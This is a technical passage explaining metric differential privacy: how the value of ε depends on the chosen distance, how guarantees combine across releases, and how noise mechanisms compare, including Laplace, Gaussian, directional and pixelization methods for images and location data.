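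The construction also treats the absence of a record as the largest possible change. Removing a user counts as a change of 5,000 days, which gives an exponent of 300 at ε = 0.3. If the earliest member of the group registered two years before anyone else in it, an observer who knows the dates could tell from the published answer whether that person was included. In this form, the guarantee hides the exact value in a record but does little against membership inference.

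### Why two values of ε may not be comparable

Because the local and metric ε have different units, *Metric-based local differential privacy for statistical applications* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2018) matches mechanisms by average displacement instead. It divides a 4.5-kilometre square of Paris into 900 cells and tunes each mechanism so that the reported cell is on average 450 metres from the true one. This gives ε = 8.25 for k-ary randomised response and ε = 0.004 per metre for the geometric mechanism, which is exponentially less likely to report a cell the further it is from the true one.

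The smaller number does not mean more privacy, because which mechanism gives the tighter bound depends on distance. For neighbouring cells, 150 metres apart, the metric mechanism lets the probability of any given report differ by a factor of up to about 1.8, while randomised response allows about 3,800. Beyond about 2.1 kilometres, randomised response gives the tighter bound. The mechanisms also behave differently despite having the same average displacement. At ε = 8.25, randomised response reports the exact cell about 81% of the time and otherwise picks any of the other 899 at random. Alvim and colleagues found that the metric mechanisms preserved the geographical distribution of 750 check-ins much better, as expected when the accuracy measure penalises long displacements.

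Even within metric differential privacy, one mechanism can have very different values of ε. Suppose a phone adds independent Laplace noise of scale 2 to every pixel of the 100 × 100 picture. The smallest valid ε depends on how its designer measures distance:

| Distance between two pictures | ε for the same noise |
|---|---|
| Manhattan, brightness from 0 to 255 | 0.002 |
| Manhattan, brightness from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
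| Euclidean, brightness from 0 to 1 | 50 |
| Largest change in any one pixel, brightness from 0 to 1 | 5,000 |
| Manhattan divided by its maximum, brightness from 0 to 1 | 5,000 |

In the first row, the designer multiplies both the brightness values and the noise by 255, which changes only the scale of the noisy picture. The Euclidean figure comes from pairs of images in which every pixel differs by the same amount c. Their Manhattan distance is 10,000c and their Euclidean distance is 100c, so ε has to be 100 times as large to allow the same factor. Xie and colleagues give a general rule for the Euclidean case, in which ε is the square root of the sum of the squares of the separate coordinates' ε values. When distance means the largest change in any coordinate, ε is the sum of those values. *Beyond Monolithic Perturbation* (2026) extends this kind of accounting to groups of attributes with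 independent noise.

The values of ε alone don't show how private each row is. The last row's ε is 2.5 million times the first's, but a black picture and a white one have an exponent of 5,000 in every row. The rows do differ in how tightly they bound other pairs. If a single pixel changes from black to white, the Manhattan rows correctly limit the exponent to 0.5, while the Euclidean row allows 50.

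Choosing the scale of the distance is therefore a privacy decision. Laud, Pankova and Pettai (2020), in *A Framework of Metrics for Differential Privacy from Local Sensitivity*, leave it to the data owner and warn that overestimating distances leads to too little noise. An owner who wants to hide salary changes of up to 1,000 euros at ε = 1 should count 1,000 euros as one unit. Counting each euro as a unit would raise the exponent in the privacy bound to 1,000 for the same change. Xie and colleagues recommend comparing standard and metric methods at settings that give an attacker the same advantage on a specific task.

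### Repeated releases

When repeated releases use the same metric, their values of ε add. Releases can also use different metrics. Suppose a phone sends a noisy photograph with ε₁ = 0.5 per unit of pixel distance, then a noisy version of the photograph's feature vector with ε₂ = 0.3 per unit of feature distance. For two photographs at pixel distance d₁ and feature distance d₂, the combined exponent is at most ε₁d₁ + ε₂d₂. If the encoder never increases distances by more than a factor of L, then d₂ ≤ L·d₁, and the exponent is at most (ε₁ + Lε₂)·d₁. With L = 4, the two releases together have ε = 1.7 per unit of pixel distance.

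Xie and colleagues warn that this rule can be very loose, because a few rare pairs may determine L, and L may be infinite. If L is infinite, the combined guarantee still holds, since ε₁d₁ + ε₂d₂ is itself a distance, but it no longer reduces to a single number per unit of pixel distance.

Standard differential privacy has much better accounting for long sequences of releases. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) starts its review from the basic result that k releases with (ε, δ) satisfy the guarantee with (kε, kδ), and then lists a large body of work that tightens it. In the form that Dwork and Roth give, the advanced composition theorem says that k releases, each with parameter ε and no δ, together satisfy the guarantee with a chosen δ and the parameter

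ε·√(2k·ln(1/δ)) + kε·(e^ε − 1).

For 1,000 releases at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001, this comes to 1.6, compared with 10 from simple addition. The total is lower because some outputs favour the true input and others favour the alternative, so the evidence partly cancels out.

Metric differential privacy has no general theorem of this kind. The standard argument needs a fixed limit on the loss from each release, but the metric limit ε·d can be arbitrarily large. One can still apply the theorem to a single pair of inputs by using ε·d in place of ε. For 1,000 releases at ε = 0.01 per unit, the total exponents are:

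| Distance | Exponent per release | Simple addition | Advanced composition, δ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 26 |
| 100 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,870 |

The theorem gives a much tighter bound than simple addition for near pairs, but a looser one by distance 100. If all inputs lie within a known distance of one another, the ε per unit calculated for the worst pair is valid for the whole domain. Xie and colleagues list such a bounded domain among the assumptions that could make advanced composition work, and note that existing results mostly concern particular mechanisms.

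### Subsampling and shuffling

Standard differential privacy also becomes stronger when a mechanism runs on a random sample of the records and observers don't know who was sampled. If each record is sampled with probability q, the privacy parameter falls from ε to ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)). With q = 1% and ε = 1, it falls to 0.017.

Xie and colleagues know of no systematic analysis of subsampling for metric differential privacy. The standard proof is difficult to adapt. It compares runs that include a person's record with runs that leave it out or draw someone else's record instead. Under the standard definition, any such replacement changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. Under metric differential privacy, this bound depends on the distance between the two records, so the privacy gain from subsampling depends on everyone else's data too.

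Shuffling is another way to strengthen the standard guarantee. A trusted intermediary puts everyone's locally randomised reports in random order before an analyst sees them. For n people and a small local ε, shuffling improves the guarantee from ε to roughly ε·√(ln(1/δ)/n), ignoring constants. *Hiding Among the Clones* (2020) gives a sharper analysis that also works well when the local ε is above 1.

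Athanasiou and colleagues show why the same step can fail for metric differential privacy. Suppose one person's value is 10 billion and everyone else's is 0. The geometric mechanism usually outputs a number close to the true one, so the large value remains recognisable no matter how thoroughly the intermediary mixes the reports.

Their solution limits each noisy number to a fixed range and writes it as a string of ones and zeros, with as many ones as the number. The intermediary then shuffles all the bits together. The shuffled bits reveal only how many ones there are, which is the sum of the noisy numbers, so the analyst can no longer pick out the large value. This produces a stronger metric guarantee, but limiting the range introduces a δ. Xie and colleagues describe achieving the same improvement without a δ as an open problem.

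Athanasiou and colleagues also examined what happens if an attacker controls the intermediary. In that case, two of their protocols protected individual reports to drastically different degrees, even though they had identical guarantees after shuffling and similar accuracy. All their protocols produce sums and averages, so they can't be used to estimate age from a single photograph.

### Protecting a training set and protecting a query

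Private training relies heavily on accounting tools that metric differential privacy lacks. The usual method, DP-SGD, draws a small random batch of training examples and calculates how each would adjust the network. It caps the size of each adjustment, adds noise to their sum and updates the network, repeating this thousands of times. The cap fixes each step's sensitivity, random sampling strengthens each step's privacy guarantee, and advanced composition keeps the total privacy loss low.

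Xie and colleagues know of no metric counterpart that adds noise to these adjustments throughout training, although some researchers have randomised the adjustments' direction under an angular distance. Under current composition results, the privacy loss from T metric releases grows in proportion to T. Under the standard theory, it grows roughly with √T when the loss per step is small. Over 10,000 steps, the loss per step is therefore multiplied by 10,000 in the metric case and by about 100 in the standard case, ignoring constants.

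DP-SGD and noise on a query image also protect different people. DP-SGD protects the people whose pictures trained the network from anyone who later inspects or queries it. Even if the age estimator had been trained with DP-SGD, the server would still receive every sender's full portrait. Noise that the phone adds to a portrait protects the sender from the server, but not the people in the training set. Protecting both groups requires both kinds of noise.

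People can also add metric noise to their pictures before contributing them to a training set. Training then counts as post-processing, so each picture keeps its guarantee no matter how many steps the training takes. According to Xie and colleagues, most uses of metric differential privacy in machine learning add noise once, to the inputs. However, each picture then needs enough noise to protect it on its own, whereas DP-SGD adds noise only to the combined adjustment from a batch. The guarantee covers the details of a picture, and may also give little protection against someone trying to learn whether the picture was in the training set.

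A training set may contain many pictures of the same person, which weakens protection applied to each picture separately. If someone contributes 100 photographs, each protected with ε = 0.5 per unit of distance, and each changes by 0.2, the total exponent is 10, so the probability of a given output can change by a factor of up to about 22,000. *Metric Differential Privacy at the User-Level Via the Earth Mover's Distance* (2024) instead treats a person's whole collection as one input. The earth mover's distance between two collections is the least movement needed to turn one into the other, so it reflects both how many items change and how far each one moves. If no two collections can be more than D apart, a guarantee with ε per unit of distance implies standard differential privacy for the person's entire contribution, with parameter ε·D.

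In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each trains a copy on its own records, and a central server combines the copies. In *Metric-privacy-inspired noise calibration in federated learning*, Sáinz-Pardo Díaz, Athanasiou and colleagues (2026) used ideas from metric differential privacy to decide how much noise a trusted server should add to the combined model. They tested the method on medical images with six ways of combining the copies. The method produced more accurate models than standard differential privacy in every scenario, and was about as effective against an attack in which one participant tries to find out whether another took part.

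The researchers state that they do not enforce metric differential privacy as a formal guarantee. Their results therefore show how the method performs against the attack they tested, but do not bound what a different attack could reveal.

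## How is noise added so that nearby inputs become hard to tell apart?

The Laplace noise on the hospital's count works because its density falls by a constant factor for each unit of distance from the true value. The same recipe works for any metric d. Given a private input x, the mechanism draws an output y with density

p(y|x) = λ·e^(−ε·d(x,y)),

where the normalising constant λ makes the total probability 1. If λ is the same for every x, it cancels when we compare two inputs:

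p(y|x) / p(y|x′) = e^(ε·(d(x′,y) − d(x,y))) ≤ e^(ε·d(x,x′)).

The last step uses the triangle inequality, d(x′,y) ≤ d(x′,x) + d(x,y). Integrating over a set S of outputs gives the definition of metric differential privacy.

Chatzikokolakis and colleagues let λ vary with the output y, since it still cancels, but it must not vary with the input x. In unbounded space, λ is the same for every x because moving x only shifts the whole density. In a bounded space, an input near the edge has fewer outputs around it and needs a larger λ. A phone should therefore add noise without restricting the result to valid brightness values, then clip it afterwards. Clipping is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

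### From a map to a picture

On a map with straight-line distance, λ is ε²/2π. Andrés and colleagues sample this noise by drawing an angle and a radius separately. The angle is uniform. The radius is at most r with probability 1 − (1 + εr)·e^(−εr), so the phone draws p uniformly between 0 and 1 and solves for r:

r = −(1/ε)·(W₋₁((p − 1)/e) + 1).

Here W₋₁ is a branch of the Lambert W function, which inverts w·e^w and is included in standard numerical libraries. The average radius is 2/ε. In the earlier setting, where the permitted factor doubles every 200 metres, the reported position is on average 577 metres from the true one, and one report in twenty is more than 1.37 kilometres off.

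In n dimensions with Euclidean distance, the phone again draws a direction and a length. For the direction, it draws n independent values from a standard normal distribution and scales the resulting vector to length 1. *Generalised Differential Privacy for Text Document Processing* (2018) proves that this construction satisfies the guarantee, and *Group privacy for personalized federated learning* (2022) uses it in federated learning. The length r has the density

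ε^n · r^(n−1) · e^(−εr) / Γ(n),

which is a Gamma distribution with shape n and scale 1/ε. Its mean is n/ε and its standard deviation is √n/ε. One can think of it as the sum of n independent exponential variables, each averaging 1/ε, so every extra dimension adds 1/ε to the average length.

*d_X-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) derives the factor r^(n−1) by integrating the noise density over the sphere of radius r, whose surface area grows as r^(n−1). The density is highest at the original input, but in high dimensions there is so much more space farther out that the output almost never lands near it.

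A simpler alternative is to add independent Laplace noise to each coordinate. *Differentially Private Multi-Sampling from Distributions* (2024) calls this the most common generalisation in the literature and contrasts it with the Euclidean version. For the same Euclidean guarantee, independent noise needs a scale of √n/ε per coordinate, which makes the noise vector about √2 times as long as in the Euclidean version.

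### The numbers for a 28×28 image

A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, each with brightness between 0 and 1, is a point in 784 dimensions. Two such images can be at most √784 = 28 apart, which is the distance between all black and all white. At ε = 0.5, as in the earlier examples, the length of the noise averages 1,568 (784/0.5), with a standard deviation of 56. The noise therefore moves an image, on average, 56 times the largest possible distance between two images.

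Spread over 784 pixels, this noise has a standard deviation of about 56 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. After clipping, more than 99% of pixels are pure black or pure white. A pixel that was white comes out brighter than mid-grey about 50.4% of the time, compared with 49.6% for one that was black.

To bring the average noise length down to 28, the phone would need ε = 28. The noise on each pixel would still be as large as the whole range of brightness, but the guarantee would be almost meaningless. For two pictures 10 apart, the probability of the same output could differ by a factor of e^280, or about 10^121. Even for two frames of a burst, 0.2 apart, it could differ by a factor of 270.

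These factors are worst cases, and in high dimensions the worst case is very rare. An output reaches the limit only if the noise points almost exactly along the line through the two pictures, and a random direction in 784 dimensions is nearly always close to perpendicular to that line. For pictures 10 apart, the guarantee at ε = 0.5 allows an exponent of 5, but the exponent for a typical output is only about 0.2, in favor of either picture. At ε = 28, the limit is 280 and the typical exponent is about 48, which is still large enough for an observer choosing between the two pictures to be right practically every time.

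A vector of eight numbers between 0 and 1 fares much better:

| | 784 pixels | 8 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible distance | 28 | 2.83 |
| Average noise length at ε = 0.5 | 1,568 | 16 |
| ε that makes the average noise length equal the largest distance | 28 | 2.83 |
| Exponent at that ε for the furthest pair | 784 | 8 |
| Exponent at that ε for a pair 36% as far apart | 280 | 2.9 |

In the last row, the permitted factor is about 17 for the eight numbers. When the noise is as long as the largest distance between inputs, the exponent for the furthest pair always equals the number of dimensions. Changing the unit of distance does not help, because ε changes with it. Another shape of noise would help little under the same guarantee, since Xie and colleagues cite proofs that Laplace noise is optimal for releasing a vector under Euclidean distance. That leaves releasing fewer numbers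 than the picture contains or accepting a different guarantee.

### Adding noise to a function of the picture

The phone can use a function to compute eight numbers from the picture and release those instead of all 784. For a given amount of noise on the eight numbers, the bound on the picture's privacy loss is proportional to the function's sensitivity.

Suppose f maps pictures to vectors and never stretches a distance by more than a factor of Δ, so that d_Y(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ Δ·d_X(x,x′) for all x and x′. If a mechanism H satisfies metric differential privacy with ε per unit of d_Y, applying H to f(x) gives

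Pr[H(f(x)) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε·d_Y(f(x),f(x′))) · Pr[H(f(x′)) ∈ S] ≤ e^(εΔ·d_X(x,x′)) · Pr[H(f(x′)) ∈ S].

The picture therefore has a guarantee of εΔ per unit of distance between pictures. To guarantee ε per unit instead, the phone runs H at ε/Δ.

For example, suppose the phone publishes only the average brightness of a 28×28 picture. Changing the picture by a Euclidean distance of 1 moves the average by at most 1/28, so Δ = 1/28. For a guarantee of 0.5 per unit of picture distance, the phone can add one-dimensional Laplace noise with ε = 0.5/Δ = 14, which gives the published average an error with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the phone instead added noise to the whole picture and the server averaged the pixels, the same guarantee would give a standard deviation of about 2, twenty times as large. The error is larger because the phone would add enough noise to protect all 784 dimensions of the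 picture, although the server uses only one.

The rule uses the largest stretch anywhere in the input space, even if typical pictures never come near it. A function with Δ = 100 needs 100 times as much noise on its output as one with Δ = 1. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues also show that the rule gives only a sufficient condition, because the combination of f and H can be more private than H alone. Simple algebra gives Δ for average brightness, but finding a useful value for a neural network is much harder.

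### Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise adds an independent normal variable with standard deviation σ to each coordinate. Its length is about σ√n, so at a fixed σ it grows with the square root of the number of dimensions rather than with the number itself. But it doesn't satisfy the definition for any finite ε. If z = (y − x)/σ is the noise in units of σ, the log-ratio for two inputs is

ln(p(y|x) / p(y|x′)) = ‖x − x′‖² / (2σ²) + z·(x − x′)/σ.

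The second term has no upper limit because z can be arbitrarily large. With σ = 1 and inputs 0 and 1, an output of −10 is e^10.5 times as likely under input 0 as under input 1, and an output of −100 is e^100.5 times as likely.

The formula shows that Gaussian noise does not satisfy metric differential privacy, although Xie and colleagues state in a footnote that mechanisms with smooth densities, "e.g., Laplace, Gaussian", do. *Lower Bounds for Rényi Differential Privacy in a Black-Box Setting* (2022) makes the same point about the standard definition. The ratio is bounded in any limited region, even one that holds almost all the probability, but not in the tails. *Privacy-Preserving Resilient Vector Consensus* (2024), which studies devices that agree on a shared vector, also finds that the ratio cannot be bounded by e^ε.

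Gaussian noise can give a finite ε if the phone clips every noisy pixel to between 0 and 1 before sending it, because the observer then never sees the extreme values. With σ = 1, ε is about 1.53 per unit of Manhattan distance, or 43 per unit of Euclidean distance for 784 pixels. Laplace noise of the same length gives a lower Euclidean ε of 28, so Gaussian noise is worse for a guarantee without a δ.

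Gaussian noise has an advantage when the designer accepts a small δ. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, points out that a single Gaussian mechanism satisfies a curve of (ε, δ) guarantees, with a larger ε for a smaller δ. Suppose the phone must limit the factor to e^5 for all pictures within distance 10 of each other, with δ = 0.00001. The smallest sufficient σ is about 8.9, which gives noise of length 250. Euclidean Laplace noise that meets the same limit with δ = 0 has length 1,568. The Gaussian noise is about a sixth as long, but still nine times as long as the distance between a black picture and a white one.

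Much of this reduction is possible because the guarantee no longer has to cover the very rare outputs where the noise points straight from one picture to the other. In practice, Gaussian and Laplace noise of equal length reveal about the same amount. With σ = 1, the Gaussian noise has length 28, and its log-ratio for two pictures 10 apart averages 50, close to the 48 for Laplace noise at ε = 28.

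The other common way to describe Gaussian noise uses the Rényi divergence. For a chosen order α > 1, it raises the ratio of the two densities to the power α, averages the result over outputs from the second input, and divides the logarithm of that average by α − 1. A rare extreme ratio contributes little at small α and more as α grows. *Location Trace Privacy Under Conditional Priors* (2021) gives the divergence between two shifted normal distributions in closed form.

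 With equal noise in every coordinate, the divergence is

α·‖x − x′‖² / (2σ²).

Concentrated geo-privacy is a distance-based guarantee built on this formula. *Function Privatization in the Local Model* (2026) defines it with a parameter ρ, the privacy loss per unit of squared distance, for pairs within a chosen distance of each other. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = Δ/√(2ρ) to a function of sensitivity Δ satisfies the guarantee. Because the loss depends on squared distance, halving the distance between two pictures cuts the loss to a quarter, but only halves the exponent in the Laplace guarantee.

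Concentrated geo-privacy also gives a tighter bound on the total privacy loss from repeated releases. An observer who sees the same picture 100 times with fresh Gaussian noise learns exactly as much as from one release with σ a tenth as large. The typical spread of the log-ratio therefore grows tenfold, whereas adding up the pure guarantees would multiply the exponent by 100.

### Noise for directions

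Sometimes only the direction of a vector matters, and the designer can scale every input to length 1. Weggenmann and Kerschbaum proposed a mechanism for such data in 2021, based on the von Mises–Fisher distribution. Given a unit vector x, it draws another unit vector y with density

C·e^(ε·x·y),

where x·y is the cosine of the angle between them. The constant C does not depend on x, because every point on a sphere looks the same from its centre. The log-ratio for two inputs is therefore

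ε·(x − x′)·y ≤ ε·‖x − x′‖·‖y‖ = ε·‖x − x′‖,

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that y has length 1. The mechanism satisfies metric differential privacy for Euclidean distance, and also for the angle between x and x′, which is never smaller than the straight-line distance. Since no two unit vectors are more than 2 apart, it satisfies local differential privacy with parameter 2ε as well.

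For unit vectors, x·y equals 1 − ‖x − y‖²/2, so this distribution's density has the same shape as a Gaussian restricted to the sphere. The restriction removes the tails that prevent ordinary Gaussian noise from having a finite ε.

It still needs a larger ε in higher dimensions to keep the noisy vector equally close to the original. For an average cosine of 0.5 between the two, ε has to be about 5 in 8 dimensions and about 520 in 784. With ε at 520, the probability of a given output can differ by a factor of up to about e^1,040 between opposite input vectors.

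Faustini, Fernandes and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Directional Noise to Deep Learning*, used the mechanism to train image classifiers. DP-SGD caps the length of each gradient, the adjustment to the model computed from a training example, and adds Gaussian noise. Their variant instead scales every gradient to length 1, replaces it with a von Mises–Fisher draw, and averages the results over the batch. They expected this to preserve the direction of each adjustment better.

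Because the two values of ε have different meanings, they compared the methods by accuracy and by resistance to attacks. The clearest difference was on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a small convolutional network:

| Noise | Accuracy | Membership inference score (50 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 78.5 |
| Gaussian, ε = 0.8 | 36.7% | 50.9 |
| Gaussian, ε = 50 | 48.9% | 51.7 |
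| Von Mises–Fisher, ε = 1 | 50.7% | 50.8 |
| Von Mises–Fisher, ε = 500 | 51.4% | 57.1 |

At the smallest ε, directional noise also left reconstructed images slightly further from the originals than Gaussian noise did. With the same network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing, neither kind of noise was clearly better.

Two points weaken the case for the formal guarantee. The proof of an overall ε assumes that no two batches share an example. That can hold for one pass through the data, but the CIFAR-10 network made 90 passes, and simple addition would multiply ε by 90. Preserved direction also makes a poor explanation for the high accuracy at ε = 1. When ε is much smaller than the number of dimensions n, the average cosine between the original and noisy gradients is only about ε/n, or about 0.0001 for a gradient with 10,000 entries. Faustini and colleagues sometimes split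 the gradient into m parts and added noise to each, which preserves more direction, but their analysis shows that the privacy parameter then grows with √m. They also report that the method can require a lot of computation in high dimensions.

### Choosing from a finite set

A noisy vector may not correspond to anything real. Noise on a word's vector rarely lands on another word, and noise on a portrait does not produce another portrait. The exponential mechanism avoids this by choosing from a fixed, finite set of outputs, with probability

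Pr[M(x) = y] = a(x)·e^(−½·ε·d(x,y)).

The normalising constant a(x) depends on the input here, because some inputs have more candidates nearby than others. The exponent includes a factor of one half to account for this. Moving from x to x′ changes the exponential term by a factor of at most e^(½·ε·d(x,x′)). Each term in the sum used to compute a(x) changes by at most the same factor, so a(x) does too. Together, the two changes multiply the probability of any output by at most e^(ε·d(x,x′)).

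Leaving out the half can break the guarantee, as an example from Xie and colleagues shows. Their small road network has five points on a one-kilometre grid, A at (0, 1), B at (1, 1), C at (0, 0), D at (1, 0) and E at (2, 0), and ε is ln 2 per kilometre. To illustrate planar Laplace noise, they weight each point by e^(−ε·d) and normalise over the five. The chance of reporting A is then 38.6% from A and 13.0% from D, a ratio of 2.96. The guarantee allows only 2.67, because A and D are √2 kilometres apart. One safe way to use planar Laplace noise here is to draw it on the continuous map and then report the nearest of the five points.

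Halving ε is unnecessary for some finite sets. For equally spaced values on a line, such as the brightness levels of a pixel, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues use a geometric mechanism that gives the two end values a larger multiplier than the values between them. The multiplier depends only on the output, so it cancels in the ratio of an output's probabilities under two inputs, and the full ε applies.

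Another problem is that many distant candidates can together outweigh a close one. Suppose a phone replaces a portrait with one of 10,000 stock portraits, of which one is identical to the original and the rest are at distance 10. At ε = 0.5, each distant portrait has only 8% of the weight of the identical one, but there are so many of them that the phone selects the identical one just 0.12% of the time. Selecting it half the time would require ε = 1.84, which allows the probability of an output to differ by a factor of about 100 million between two inputs at distance 10.

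Restricting the choice to a few close matches for each input would improve accuracy, but it can break the guarantee. If a candidate is available for one portrait but not for a slightly different one, anyone who sees that candidate in the output can rule out the second portrait. Xie and colleagues raise a similar concern about CusText, a text mechanism that builds a separate short list of replacements for each word.

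### Letting an optimiser choose the probabilities

All the mechanisms so far treat outputs at the same distance from the input alike, even if one is much more useful than the other. Optimised mechanisms instead make every probability k(y|x) a variable and minimise the expected cost

Σ_x Σ_y π(x)·k(y|x)·c(x,y),

where π(x) says how common each input is and c(x,y) is the cost of reporting y when the truth is x. The privacy condition k(y|x) ≤ e^(ε·d(x,x′))·k(y|x′) is linear in these variables, so a standard linear programming solver can find the cheapest mechanism.

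On the same five-point network, Xie and colleagues consider a driver heading east, and penalise reports that are too far west but not those too far east. From D, the points B to the north and E to the east are equally close by road, and the exponential mechanism reports each 19.5% of the time. The optimised mechanism reports E 83% of the time and B 17%, with the same privacy guarantee. That guarantee holds even if π is wrong, though the usefulness of the reports depends on π.

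With N inputs and N outputs, the problem has N² variables and about N³ privacy conditions, which makes it slow to solve. Bordenabe and colleagues reduced the number of conditions by linking nearby locations into a network in which the route between any two is at most, for example, 1.1 times the direct distance. They impose the condition only on linked pairs, using ε/1.1 in place of ε. Multiplying the factors along a route then gives at most e^(ε·d) for every pair. For 75 locations in Beijing, this cut the fastest computation from 29 minutes to 55 seconds. A looser network reduces accuracy somewhat. In their test with 50 locations, the median expected error rose from 0.95 to 1.02 kilometres as the allowed factor increased from 1.05 to 1.2.

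Dividing a continuous map into cells can also violate the guarantee near cell boundaries. If the phone treats every position as the centre of its cell, two people a metre apart on opposite sides of a boundary get the output probabilities of two cell centres kilometres apart. Qiu (2026), in *Interpolation-Based Optimization for Enforcing ℓp-Norm Metric Differential Privacy*, found such violations in about 1.8% of test cases for a linear program on a map of Rome at ε = 0.2 per kilometre.

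Qiu's alternative optimises the probabilities only at the corners of each cell and interpolates their logarithms in between, one coordinate at a time. The interpolated probabilities no longer add up to 1, and normalising them can double ε. The method therefore starts from ε/2, and the exponential mechanism includes a factor of one half for the same reason. The tests found no violations of the privacy guarantee. In Rome at ε = 1, the method's expected utility loss was 3.38, compared with 8.44 for planar Laplace noise and 2.43 for the linear program that violated the guarantee. A much simpler method, which uses Bayes' rule to move the output of a fixed-noise mechanism to a more plausible location, had a loss of 3.58.

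Liu and Qiu (2026), in *A Graph-Based Framework for Extending Metric Differential Privacy Mechanisms*, generalise this approach to extensions in several stages, from a coarse grid to finer ones. They prove that the final mechanism is valid if and only if each local extension satisfies the guarantee, overlapping regions have the same probabilities for the points they share, and later stages preserve the guarantee that earlier stages established between regions. In their comparison, methods that split the linear program into parts have handled about 1,000 inputs, methods that optimise for local areas 2,500 to 6,000, and extension methods 40,000 to 130,000.

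Those numbers are large for a map but tiny for images. A 28×28 image with only black and white pixels has 2^784 possible values, or about 10^236. Interpolation has the same problem, because a cell has four corners on a map, 256 in eight dimensions and 2^784 in the space of these images. For whole images, designers therefore have to use noise with a fixed formula or first reduce the image to a few numbers.

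## What is protected when distance is measured in pixels?

A metric guarantee hides differences between nearby images, so what it protects depends on which images are close under the metric. The simplest metrics compare two images pixel by pixel. The L1, or Manhattan, distance adds up the changes in brightness at every pixel. The L2, or Euclidean, distance squares the changes, adds them and takes the square root, so one large change counts for more than many small ones with the same total. The L∞ distance is the largest change at any single pixel. A fourth metric counts the changed pixels, regardless of the size of each change.

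### Which pictures count as near

Take a greyscale picture of 100 × 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and change it in three ways:

| Change | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel becomes 0.1 brighter | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| Stripes two pixels wide, filling the picture, shift by one pixel | 5,000 | 71 | 1 | 5,000 |
| A white patch of 4 × 4 pixels turns black | 16 | 4 | 1 | 16 |

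The brighter and shifted pictures show the same scene as the original. The black patch might add a mole to a small portrait or close one of its eyes. Yet the patched picture is closest to the original under L1, L2 and the pixel count. Under L∞, the brighter picture is closest, and the patched and shifted pictures are equally far from the original.

With ε = 0.5 per unit of L2 distance, the probability of an output may differ by a factor of up to 7.4 for the patch, 148 for the brightness change and about 2 × 10¹⁵ for the shift. This ordering suits a sender who wants to hide a mole, but not a service that needs to know whether the eye is closed, because the guarantee allows the service to learn far more about the camera's position than about the eye.

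Pixel distances are also poorly suited to hiding identity. All four ignore where in the picture the changes occur and whether a pixel becomes lighter or darker. Suppose aligned portraits of two people differ by 0.1 at every pixel, with some pixels lighter and others darker. Two portraits of one person are equally far apart if brighter lighting raises every pixel by 0.1, so no choice of ε guarantees more protection for identity than for lighting.

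*Image Pixelization with Differential Privacy* (Fan, 2018) describes a similar problem in measuring image quality. Subtracting a fixed value from every pixel produces a large squared error, although the picture looks much the same. The paper therefore also reports structural similarity, a score that compares local patterns as well as brightness and contrast.

### Pixelization with noise

Fan's paper was the first to offer differential privacy for publishing individual images. It treats two images as neighbours if they have the same dimensions and differ in at most m pixels. This gives a radius-limited guarantee with radius m and δ = 0, where distance is the number of pixels that differ.

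Brightness here runs from 0 to 255, so changing m pixels can change the image by up to 255m in L1 distance. If the phone added Laplace noise directly to the pixels, with m = 16 and ε = 0.5, the noise would need a scale of 255 × 16/0.5 = 8,160 grey levels, and almost every pixel would come out pure black or pure white.

Fan's method first pixelizes the picture, which means dividing it into cells of b × b pixels and replacing each cell with its average. One pixel can move the average of its cell by at most 255/b². Changing m pixels can therefore move all the averages by a combined total of at most 255m/b², whether the pixels lie in one cell or many. The phone adds independent Laplace noise to each average with scale

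255m / (b²ε),

and clips the results to the range from 0 to 255. With Fan's default values of m = 16, b = 16 and ε = 0.5, the scale is 4,080/128, or about 32 grey levels. A face of 92 × 112 pixels becomes 42 noisy cells.

For colour images, *Obfuscation of Images via Differential Privacy* (2021) multiplies the scale by the number of colour channels, because a changed pixel can differ in every channel. This raises the default scale to about 96.

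Larger cells need less noise but lose more detail. Doubling b cuts the noise scale to a quarter, and in Fan's tests the pictures came closer to the originals as b grew, because the reduction in noise outweighed the loss of detail. Using cells addresses the problem of high-dimensional noise by releasing fewer numbers than the picture contains.

### What the guarantee promises about a face

Fan intends m to cover the object that needs protection. In the paper's examples, a pedestrian in a street scene takes up about 360 pixels and the eyes in a small portrait about 120. Both are much larger than the default m of 16. With the default noise at ε = 0.5, changing the eyes can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to 43, and removing the pedestrian can change it by a factor of up to 77,000. Setting m to 360 would restore the intended factor of 1.65 for the pedestrian but raise the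 noise scale to 717 grey levels.

A whole face is larger still. Aligned portraits of two people, each with 10,000 pixels, may differ in every pixel. Turning one into the other takes 10,000/16 = 625 steps of 16 pixels, so the guarantee allows their output probabilities to differ by a factor of up to e^(625ε). At ε = 0.5, this is about 5 × 10¹³⁵. Limiting the factor to e would require ε = 0.0016 and a noise scale of about 10,000 grey levels.

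The bound assumes that every pixel changes from black to white or the reverse. If the averages of the two portraits instead differ by 25 grey levels in every cell, the largest possible factor is about 2 × 10¹³, and the logarithm of the ratio averages about 9. An observer who knows that the picture shows one of these two portraits would nearly always identify the right one. Differences that cancel within a cell do not change its average, so the averaging hides them even without noise.

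The formal guarantee therefore covers small details. It makes it hard to tell whether a given group of 16 pixels showed one thing or another, but provides practically no assurance that the identity of the person pictured stays hidden.

Even the promise about small details assumes that hiding m pixels is enough to hide what they showed. Fan's later paper, *Privacy Challenges and Solutions for Image Data Sharing*, questions this assumption for images because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. The paper shows a picture rebuilt with high accuracy from a small sample of its pixels. An observer can likewise guess a hidden patch of skin from the skin around it.

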